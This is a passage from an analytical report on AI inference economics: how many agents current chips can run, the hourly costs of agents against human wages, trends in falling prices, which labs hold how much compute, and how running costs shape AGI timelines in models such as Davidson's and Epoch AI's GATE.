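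The table compares this with the Epoch AI counts and Dean's summary figure for late 2027. The last column gives the number of agents running at once per H100e. The calculation treats each GB200 or GB300 as 2.5 H100e, uses the reconstructed 33 million GB300s for the memory-based counts and assumes 15 to 20 million H100e worldwide in March 2026.

| Estimate | Published | Count | Hardware | What counts as one | Agents at once per H100e |
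|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain comparison | October 2025 | 100,000 | OpenAI's chips for running models | A copy using 10¹⁵ FLOP/s nonstop | 0.2 |
| Tokens per worker | October 2025 | 7 million | OpenAI's chips for running models | One person's eight-hour day | 5 |
| Digital employees | March 2026 | 6.8 million | The world's AI chips | An agent with 10 to 100 times a person's written output | 0.3 to 0.5 |
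| Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | 14 to 570 million | GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 | A stream of 35 tokens a second | 2 to 66 |
| Frontier models | October 2026 | 33 to 171 million | Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | A session running nonstop | 0.4 to 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | October 2026 | 1.9 billion | Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | A session running nonstop | 23 |
| *AI 2027*, late 2027 | April 2025 | 1 million | 6% of the leading company's chips | A copy thinking at 50 times human speed | 1 |

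The largest count is 19,000 times the smallest, mostly because the counts cover different amounts of hardware. OpenAI had 480,000 H100e for running models in 2025, and the memory shipped through 2027 is enough for about 170 times as many. Per H100e, the counts differ by a factor of about 300, and much of that difference comes from the choice of model and context length. When those are similar, the estimates agree well. A calculation for Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens of input gives 50 streams per chip, and a measured test of DeepSeek V4 Pro with a similar input gave 57.5.

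Denain and colleagues estimate that one H100e can run about five frontier agents, each generating more than 90 tokens a second, while Li estimates at most two. Models changed and contexts grew between the two studies, but the estimates also differ because Denain and colleagues count only arithmetic. Li's figures are safer to use for agents with long contexts.

The estimates also differ in how much work they assume an agent does in an hour, and this assumption affects the size of the workforce more than any detail of the chips. Li and Bye treat an agent's hour as equal to a person's, while acknowledging that agents can work much faster. Dean multiplies by 50 and 01.me by up to 100. METR's tasks suggest that an agent running at 35 tokens a second works at or below roughly a person's pace. More chip data can't settle the question, because the answer depends on what the model can do with its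 tokens.

### Work the models can't yet do

These counts apply only to tasks the model can already do. In 2025, most jobs included some task that GPT-5 would fail at no matter how many tokens it used.

This was still true a year later. Epoch AI gave frontier models open-ended tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that by October 2026 the models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

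An early AGI would by definition do most of this work, so the counts would apply to whole jobs. But if it used ten times as many tokens per hour of human work as GPT-5 did, OpenAI's 2025 chips could run only 700,000 workers instead of 7 million.

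## What an agent costs per hour

Even an AGI that could do a whole job would replace few people if it cost more than they did. The cost of its chips sets a floor under the price a company can charge without losing money. Suppose that each chip in a GB300 NVL72 rack rents for $5 an hour, an illustrative figure, so that all 72 cost $360. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model with a 1-millisecond delay per token, that cost divides among the agents as follows:

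| Agents on the rack | Tokens per second each | Cost per agent-hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,020 | 27 | $0.18 | $1.83 |
| 500 | 95 | $0.72 | $2.11 |
| 200 | 187 | $1.80 | $2.67 |
| 50 | 365 | $7.20 | $5.46 |
| 1 | 530 | $360 | $189 |

A fast agent does more work in an hour than a slow one, so their costs differ less per task than per hour. GPT-5 typically used up to a million tokens on a software task that takes a human an hour. For a task of a million tokens, one of the 2,020 slow agents would take about ten hours, at a chip cost of $1.83. One of the 50 fast agents would take 46 minutes and cost $5.46. An agent with the rack to itself would take 31 minutes and cost $189.

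A developer that owns its data centre pays less than $5 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and the whole data centre lasts five years, a chip costs about $2 an hour before interest. At that rate, every cost in the table would fall by about 60%.

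The measured tests give a similar spread. One GB300 served 57.5 agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so at $5 per chip-hour each agent would cost 9 cents an hour. Kimi K3 used a whole GB300 for each request, so an agent using it would cost $5 an hour.

### From the cost of chips to a price

Besides busy chips, customers pay for idle chips, the ordinary processors that run the agents' tools, the seller's profit and failed attempts. The next table adds these costs one at a time. The profit share is Epoch AI's guess for OpenAI, and the other numbers are illustrative.

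| Cost per agent-hour | One of 2,020 slow agents | One of 50 fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | $0.18 | $7.20 |
| Chips idle half the time | $0.36 | $14.40 |
| Plus $0.10 for running tools | $0.46 | $14.50 |
| Price if half of it is profit | $0.91 | $29 |
| Price per successful hour if half the attempts fail | $1.83 | $58 |

These additions multiply the chip cost by eight to ten. Tools add very little to the fast agent's cost but more than a quarter to the slow agent's.

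Li and Bye estimate revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year from a fifth of their hardware, which allows a rough check on the price. If the lower revenue goes with the lower number of agents, customers would pay about $45 per agent-hour at the lower estimate and $18 at the higher one. The $29 for a fast agent falls between these figures, but the inputs are so uncertain that this may be a coincidence.

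### Ord's hourly costs

Hardware costs don't show how much computing a model needs to finish a job. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate this from tests of real models. He calculates an "hourly" cost by dividing the price of one attempt at a task by the time the task takes a person. If an attempt costs $20 and a person would need two hours, the rate is $10 an hour, however long the model takes.

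Ord asked METR what its tests cost, but METR's spending was a poor guide because it runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than that takes. He instead used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, which plots the length of task a model completes half the time against the money spent on each task.

On this chart, every fixed hourly cost is a straight line. For each model, Ord found the lowest-cost line that just touches the model's curve. The point where they touch, which he calls the sweet spot, gives the model's cheapest hourly rate. Past that point, each extra dollar extends the task length by less. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the tasks by only 1%. These are the rates he read off the chart:

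| Worker and task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 at its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 at the start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 at its sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 on 1.5-hour tasks, its limit | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 |

An attempt by GPT-5 therefore cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a 2-hour one. The longer task cost about 25 times as much, though it was less than three times as long. A person's cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of the task. The models fail half the time at every point on the chart, so the cost per success is higher than the cost per attempt.

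Ord doubts some of these figures. METR's page suggested that it had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an older model, so the true costs could be several times lower. A later METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. Ord found that models able to do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, but the correlation was weak and the sample small. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

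Longer tasks also need more computing simply because they involve more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is larger, and argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending. Ord divides cost by human time, which already removes the part of the increase proportional to task length. GPT-5's hourly rate still rises from $13 to $120 after that correction.

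For later models, the available costs are per benchmark task, with no estimate of how long each task would take a human. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (September 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, up from $3.14 for its predecessor, Fable 5. Its comparisons imply about $2.10 for Claude Opus 5 and about $1.05 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 scored 66 and Sol scored 61, so Fable 5.1 cost three and a half times as much per task for five more points. The pattern Ord describes, in which the last bit of performance is very expensive, still held a year after GPT-5.

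### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The price of the best performance has risen, while the price of matching last year's performance has fallen. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) measured how the lowest cost of reaching a given score changed on five benchmarks. Averaged over all five, it fell 13-fold per year, or 47% per quarter. The cost includes all the tokens a model uses, so a model with a low price per token but long outputs gets no advantage.

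*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. This price drop, equivalent to about 80-fold a year, was unusually fast. The average was 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

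The fall in costs also slows with time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this happens because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up, but they didn't test that explanation. The slowdown appeared on only three of the five benchmarks, according to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study by Pplware.

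Companies may train small models to do well on well-known tests, which would make a given level of ability look cheaper than it is. A reader of the summary added that investors cover AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the decline in prices.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and kept only models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score. The decline was 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The 90% interval for mathematics runs from 5 to 26, so the result is compatible with Emberson and Roodman's.

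SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, is the test closest to agents' work, but it provides the least evidence. The estimated decline is 4.7-fold a year, based on 13 data points, and the uncertainty interval is wide enough to include no decline.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. They reached the threefold figure by looking only at open models, which should sell near cost because anyone can serve them, and adjusting for falling hardware prices.

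Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of a fixed score fell. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if computing gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much as before. Some runs of SWE-bench Verified now cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

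### Price per token and price per task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest decline. It uses a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, which compares the list prices of all the models on sale, not only the cheapest, after adjusting for their ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). An index that follows only models already on sale fell 7%, because companies seldom cut a model's price and instead release a better one at a similar price.

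Zhu's result depends on how far apart the ability scale places the models. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changes the ranking, but it slows the estimated decline to about 29% a year, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. The index also didn't fall between January and July 2026.

Models differ, however, in how many tokens they need for the same work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million, at about a third of the total cost, so each of its tokens must have cost almost three times as much. A per-token price index would record part of this change as a price increase.

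Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data can't show whether it rose or fell. The token counts come from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. They also cover just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version and says the series can't be used to test the 13-fold decline.

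People still cite much faster price declines. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Those figures are per token, and Epoch AI later called them less than ideal evidence because they don't account for how many tokens reasoning models use.

### Whether the cost burden lasts

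Ord concludes that METR's trend will increasingly overstate what AI can do at a practical price. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which must be paid for on every task. He estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of use takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If so, developers can't easily lower running costs through more training.

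In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that the cost can be high at first, but disputes how long it stays high. Ord's chart compares only models that were among the best when they came out, so it can't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. Developers can lower the cost by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's reasoning, teaching models to reason more briefly and serving them more efficiently, and chips also improve. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a software project that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

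It also gives little weight to the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and in a later study one training method improved with scale more than twice as fast as another.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend it describes could slow. Models below a certain size may never make capable agents, and small models trained by imitation tend to be brittle in ways that benchmarks don't detect.

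Ord and Epoch AI both expect costs to fall after a wait, but they differ over how long the wait is. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest how it could change. If the cost of the best performance triples each year while the cost of any fixed level of performance falls 13-fold, each year's new abilities take about five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. With an 18-fold rise and a 5-fold fall, they take almost two years longer. Affordable AI would advance at about 70% of the frontier's pace in the first case and 36% in the second. Epoch AI's view that no particular ability stays expensive for long is therefore compatible with Ord's view that the gap between what is possible and what is affordable is widening.

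The gap matters less if the value of AI's work grows faster than its cost. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* attributes this argument to OpenAI. The participant finds it implausible to assume a constant wage, under which a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. A chip shortage would have the opposite effect, since Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models while ordinary users move to smaller ones.

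### When an agent is cheaper than a person

An employer who tries an agent pays for the attempt and for someone to check the result. With some probability the work is good, and the employer saves the cost of a person doing it. The agent is therefore worth using when

cost of an attempt + cost of checking it < success rate × cost of a person doing the task

The same rule applies whether the employer reruns the agent after a failure or gives the task to a person, provided that failed attempts do no harm and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

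By Ord's figures for GPT-5's 2-hour task, a software engineer costs $240, an attempt by the agent also costs $240, and half the attempts succeed. If the engineer needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, that adds $30, so the employer spends $270 for an expected saving of $120. Repeating the attempt until one succeeds would cost $540 on average, more than twice as much as the engineer. The agent would break even if an attempt cost $90.

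An early AGI might start much further from that price. The table shows how long the cost of an attempt would take to fall to $90 from $240 and from a hypothetical $24,000, if the success rate, the wage and the checking time stay the same.

| Rate of decline | Starting at $240 | Starting at $24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold a year, slowing steadily to 4.7-fold after two years (Emberson and Roodman) | 3 months | 1.8 years |
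| 13-fold a year (Emberson and Roodman's average) | 5 months | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold a year (top of Gundlach and colleagues' range) | 5 months | 2.4 years |
| 5-fold a year (bottom of the same range) | 7 months | 3.5 years |
| 40% a year (Zhu, with no change in tokens per task) | 23 months | 11 years |

The last row suits agents least because it leaves out any savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu also warns against using the 18-month trend as a forecast. But the faster rates come mostly from exam questions and puzzles, so an employer with long office tasks can't rely on them either.

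Lower wages postpone the break-even point. If the worker who does and checks the task earns $30 an hour instead of $120, an attempt has to cost less than $22.50. Reaching that threshold takes another six or seven months if costs fall 13-fold a year, and more than two and a half years longer at Zhu's rate.

Checking an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. If the engineer in the example needed an hour to check each attempt, the check would cost $120, as much as the expected saving, so the agent would not be worth using even if it were free. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human checking is already the main cost of complex tasks.

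Long tasks make this worse because they give an agent more chances to fail. *Agent economics*, another post on the forum, uses a rule that Ord derived from METR's data, in which an agent that succeeds on half of 1-hour tasks succeeds on about 25% of 2-hour tasks and 6% of 4-hour tasks. At $120 an hour, a 4-hour task costs $480, so a 6% chance of success is worth about $30, which a 15-minute check at the same rate would use up. *On economics of A(S)I agents* also tries a rule under which success falls less steeply with task length, and still finds that costs eventually rise too high.

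An early AGI should succeed more often, which would make each attempt worth considerably more. At a 90% success rate, the engineer's employer could pay up to $186 for an attempt at the 2-hour task. The remaining uncertainty is how many tokens the system would need. On the full rack, $120 covers the chip time to generate 66 million tokens, 66 times the most that GPT-5 typically used for an hour of human work. After adding idle time, tools, profit and failures at the rates assumed above, $120 buys only about 6 million. If an early AGI needed 10 million tokens for an hour of human work, ten times GPT-5's upper figure, it would be far cheaper than an engineer for a developer that kept its own chips busy, but it could cost a customer more than the engineer.

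## Who has the hardware, and what that says about dates

A developer that runs an early AGI on chips it already controls pays far less per agent than an outside customer would, so it matters who controls the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the total, and Google and Meta together owned about a third. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies.

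A list of owners is therefore a poor guide to who could run AGI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) instead estimates how much computing power each of five leading US labs uses, whoever owns it. The table gives the estimates for December 2025.

| Lab | H100e in use | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
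| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure is one of the firmest, because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures to chip counts by assuming that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling shortly before, and dividing the power by what each type of chip draws. This gives estimates of 103,000 H100e for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1.7 million for 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported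 cloud spending gives nearly the same figure for 2025 but about 30% more for 2024.

The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both could be true if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

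Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had 20% to 30% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, depending on how long chips take to enter service after they are sold. With the Google and Meta labs included, the total is still below half. The rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose what people see on social media, among other things. Those chips could run AGIs too, but someone would have to outbid their current users.

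A few sites hold a large part of the hardware a lab uses. At the end of 2025, the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equal to 470,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis together had about 550,000 H100e. SpaceXAI has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, around 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, and it plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million.

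In October 2026 Anthropic published an S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the deals named in the filing and gets a larger total of roughly $800 billion through 2036. That sum mixes minimum payments, upper limits and estimates, and Anthropic left its own total blank.

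The terms of these deals affect how easily a lab could lose its hardware. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses the chips, and it can leave only if they seriously breach the contract. But from early 2027, either side can end Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice. A lab that built an AGI on hardware rented on terms like SpaceXAI's could lose part of its fleet to a competitor within three months.

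### How a developer divides its chips

A lab uses its chips to train new models, run experiments, serve customers and run agents for its own staff. Hardly any lab publishes the full breakdown, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and customers in 2025. In 2024 research took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

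Anthropic's accounts show a heavier weight on research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing, and Tom's Hardware calculates the division as follows:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |

A year earlier, customers had accounted for up to 44%. Anthropic says it treats all its computing power as one pool, so it can presumably move chips between these uses quickly.

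Outsiders have to estimate how much of Google's and Meta's computing fleets goes to their AI labs. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's computing power for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, and thinks anything from a third to two thirds is plausible. Meta's lab competes for chips with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, which analysts believe used about half of the company's chips.

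None of these figures separates out a lab's own agents. *AI 2027* assumes that running AI researchers takes 6% of a lab's compute, and until recently there was no real case to compare with that.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of figures it intends to update regularly. One of them is the number of agents at work. On its most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

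Anthropic's chips could hold many more agents than the 30,000 it reported. The memory-based estimates for frontier models imply between 0.4 and 2 agents per H100e. At those rates, the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could hold 480,000 to 2.4 million agents, or 16 to 80 times as many as it reported. The 30,000 agents would need 15,000 to 75,000 H100e, between 1% and 6% of that fleet. The true share was probably lower, since the fleet had grown by August. *AI 2027*'s 6% is at the top of the range.

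Anthropic's customers consistently want more computing power than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the S-1, so the gap doesn't show that the company had spare capacity for hundreds of thousands of agents. While a chip runs an internal agent, it can't earn revenue or train the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If more customers were waiting, each extra dollar of chip time for internal agents could have cost it several dollars in lost sales.

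The count also excludes any agents Anthropic may run on other platforms. It leaves out the experiments that AI research agents start, which can take far more chips than generating the agents' own text. Anthropic may also prefer to run its agents fast, which takes more hardware per agent.

Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, which gives a rough idea of how busy the agents are. If all the decisions came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, a typical turn takes about 11 seconds at 60 tokens a second, including the wait for tools. Anthropic's agents may spend much of their time waiting for long programs or experiments to finish, or a "decision" could cover several turns.

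Running 30,000 agents has not transformed the pace of research so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR had unusually close access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the doubling came from agents.

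### China, renters and users of open models

China's holdings are harder to count because some of the chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e. The low end is somewhat less than OpenAI used at the end of 2024, and the high end is nearly as much as it used a year later. Chinese companies also have chips from Huawei and chips they bought legally. But if five US companies own 71% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, everyone else shares fewer than 6 million. That remainder includes SpaceXAI and cloud companies such as CoreWeave, so China's share must be well below 6 million, unless the ownership data miss many smuggled chips.

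At 0.4 to 2 agents per H100e, the smuggled chips could run between 116,000 and 3.2 million frontier agents. These rates come from Nvidia's newest racks, and older chips would do much worse, as the H200 did in Artificial Analysis' test. The smuggled chips also belong to many buyers, who would have to pool them to run one very large workforce.

Companies without their own chips can rent them. According to SemiAnalysis price surveys quoted by Epoch AI, an H200 rented for $1.60 an hour and a GB300 for $3.96 on long contracts in August 2025. By May 2026 prices had risen by about 30%, so a full GB300 rack would cost around $370 an hour, or $3.2 million a year, which many medium-sized companies could afford.

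These companies can't rent the weights of the best models. They can use Claude or GPT through a cloud service on the developer's terms, or load a model whose weights are public. Edwards and Emberson found that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The gap can be longer. Kimi K2.6, for example, took about nine months to catch up with GPT-5. If an early AGI followed the four-month pattern, anyone with enough chips could run a similar system within half a year. For that to happen, another developer would have to be able to build one and be willing to publish its weights, and a government might forbid publication.

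The table shows what different amounts of hardware can run in late 2026. The first row is a calculation for a hypothetical model, the next two use test measurements, and the last applies the range of 0.4 to 2 agents per H100e.

| Hardware | What it can run | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card with 24 GB of memory | One agent, or a few with short contexts, on a model of about 30 billion parameters | Almost anyone with a gaming PC |
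| One server of eight H200s | 11 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | A small company or university department, for about $17 an hour |
| One GB300 rack of 72 chips | 4,140 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 72 on Kimi K3 at 50 tokens a second | A medium-sized company, for about $370 an hour |
| One very large data centre (470,000 H100e) | 190,000 to 940,000 agents on frontier models | The largest cloud companies, and labs that rent from them |

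A newer server would run far more than 11 agents, since eight B300s ran 384 sessions of the same model in AgentX, though under different speed requirements.

If an early AGI needs about as much hardware as DeepSeek V4 Pro, thousands of organisations could run one. Only the hardware in the first two rows would be cheap and common enough for Byrnes's worry about untraceable systems to apply. If the AGI needs 100 times as much hardware per agent, the full rack would run about 41 agents. The server would run none, assuming the extra hardware goes to each agent separately.

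### How running costs enter forecasts

Davidson's 2023 model estimates when someone will be able to train AGI and, unlike many forecasts, how many AI workers there would be afterwards. It starts from an estimate of how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do every cognitive task, given the algorithms of the time. Easier tasks require less training computation. In each simulated year, higher spending, better chips and better algorithms allow a larger training run. AI can take over a task once the largest run exceeds the amount that task requires and there are enough chips to run the AI on it.

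In the model, AI workers then raise economic output, which pays for more chips, and do research on chips and software, which brings the next thresholds closer. Davidson measures the speed of takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. If AI workers need a lot of hardware to run, the systems that can do 20% or 50% of tasks contribute little to research, and AGI arrives later than it would if they needed less.

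Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the same loop with more economics. The model has three parts:

1. Investment in chips and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how good the algorithms are. It goes either to training or to running models.
2. The amount used for training determines which tasks AI can do. The amount used for running determines how many digital workers are available for those tasks.
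3. People, digital workers and other capital produce the economy's output. Part of the output goes back into AI, and the cycle begins again.

In GATE, if the cost of running an AI worker rises a hundredfold, AI can still do the same tasks at first, but there are only a hundredth as many digital workers. Output then grows less, which leaves less to invest in later training runs. A hundredfold fall in cost has a smaller effect, because GATE allows for tasks that depend on each other. A huge supply of digital workers for some tasks is worth little while people still have to do the others.

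GATE also assumes that one planner makes all investment decisions for the good of consumers. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop and is likely to build data centres earlier than real companies would. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to lower investment and slow automation. Another accounts for investors underfunding research that partly benefits others. The model leaves out shortages of training data, which could delay AGI no matter how many chips were available.

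### First demonstration and wide deployment

The amount of hardware needed to run each AGI affects the date when AGIs do a large share of the world's work much more than the date when someone first shows that an AGI works. A demonstration needs only one or a few AGIs, and even an AGI that took 10,000 H100e would occupy less than 1% of the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Wide deployment needs millions of chips. For a rough calculation, suppose the first AGI appears when its developer has 7 million H100e and uses 6% of them for research agents, while the world has 50 million. Forecasts and recent growth imply totals close to these for the end of 2026. Deployment counts as wide when a quarter of the world's chips can run 100 million AGIs, about the number of knowledge workers in the United States. The world's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the hardware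 each AGI needs by two-thirds each year. Renting one H100e costs $2 an hour.

| H100e per AGI at first | Chip cost per AGI-hour | Research agents at the developer | AGIs on a quarter of the world's chips | Years until wide deployment is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.02 | 42 million | 1.25 billion | 0 |
| 1 | $2 | 420,000 | 12.5 million | 0.9 |
| 100 | $200 | 4,200 | 125,000 | 2.9 |

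A hundredfold increase in hardware per AGI delays wide deployment by two years here, because chips and algorithms together improve about tenfold a year. If algorithms stopped improving, the delay would be almost four years. The last column gives only the wait for hardware. Even the cheapest AGI wouldn't take over office work as soon as it was demonstrated, because companies would still have to test it, reorganise around it and settle who is responsible for its mistakes.

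The hourly price of running an AGI matters as well as the number of chips. At $200 an hour, an AGI would cost more than a $120-an-hour software engineer and would be worth using only for unusually valuable work. This is the slow start that Davidson considered. At 2 cents an hour, enough chips to replace most office workers would already exist, so the compute overhang would be extreme.

The developer's research would also speed up by very different amounts. Suppose it has 1,000 human researchers, each AGI can do the work of one of them, and research speed rises with the size of the workforce to the power of 0.7, as in the earlier examples. The 4,200 expensive AGIs would make research about three times as fast, the 420,000 about 69 times, and the 42 million about 1,700 times. The last two figures are hard to believe, given the limits on parallel research that Trammell describes. The same rule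 would give an 11-fold speed-up for 30,000 agents, whereas METR found that Anthropic was only about twice as fast as a year before. This comparison is a reason to distrust large speed-ups calculated from a count of agents, though it doesn't refute the rule, because Anthropic's agents were not AGIs and still needed people to direct them.

Faster algorithmic progress would also shorten the wait for hardware. AGIs that are cheap to run would shorten it most, although the wait would already be shortest in that case. If AGIs were expensive to run, there would be too few of them at first to help much.

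The reason an AGI is expensive to run can affect the date of the demonstration itself. If it is expensive because the model is 100 times as large, training costs rise too. A dense model of that size takes 100 times as much computation to train on the same amount of text. Epoch AI notes that the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms also made training three times as efficient each year, a hundredfold increase would delay the demonstration by a little under two years. If the amount of text had to grow in proportion to the model, training would take 10,000 times as much computation and the delay would be about three and a half years.

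An AGI can also be expensive to run because it thinks for 100 times as long. In that case the first demonstration may come earlier, because the developer can spend more on each task instead of waiting until it can train a better model. Ordinary companies would then have a long wait before they could afford the system. A forecast based on training costs alone would put the first demonstration too late and the date when ordinary companies could afford the system too early.

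The labs can't keep increasing their share of the world's computing power indefinitely, which matters more for later dates. In an example from Epoch AI, the two largest labs start with 20% of the total, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their growth depends on how fast factories can make chips. Keeping up fourfold annual growth would mean more than doubling spending on AI data centres every year, starting from around $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the economy dramatically. If the world's computing power only doubled each year, the most expensive AGI in the table would take 3.7 years to reach wide deployment instead of 2.9.
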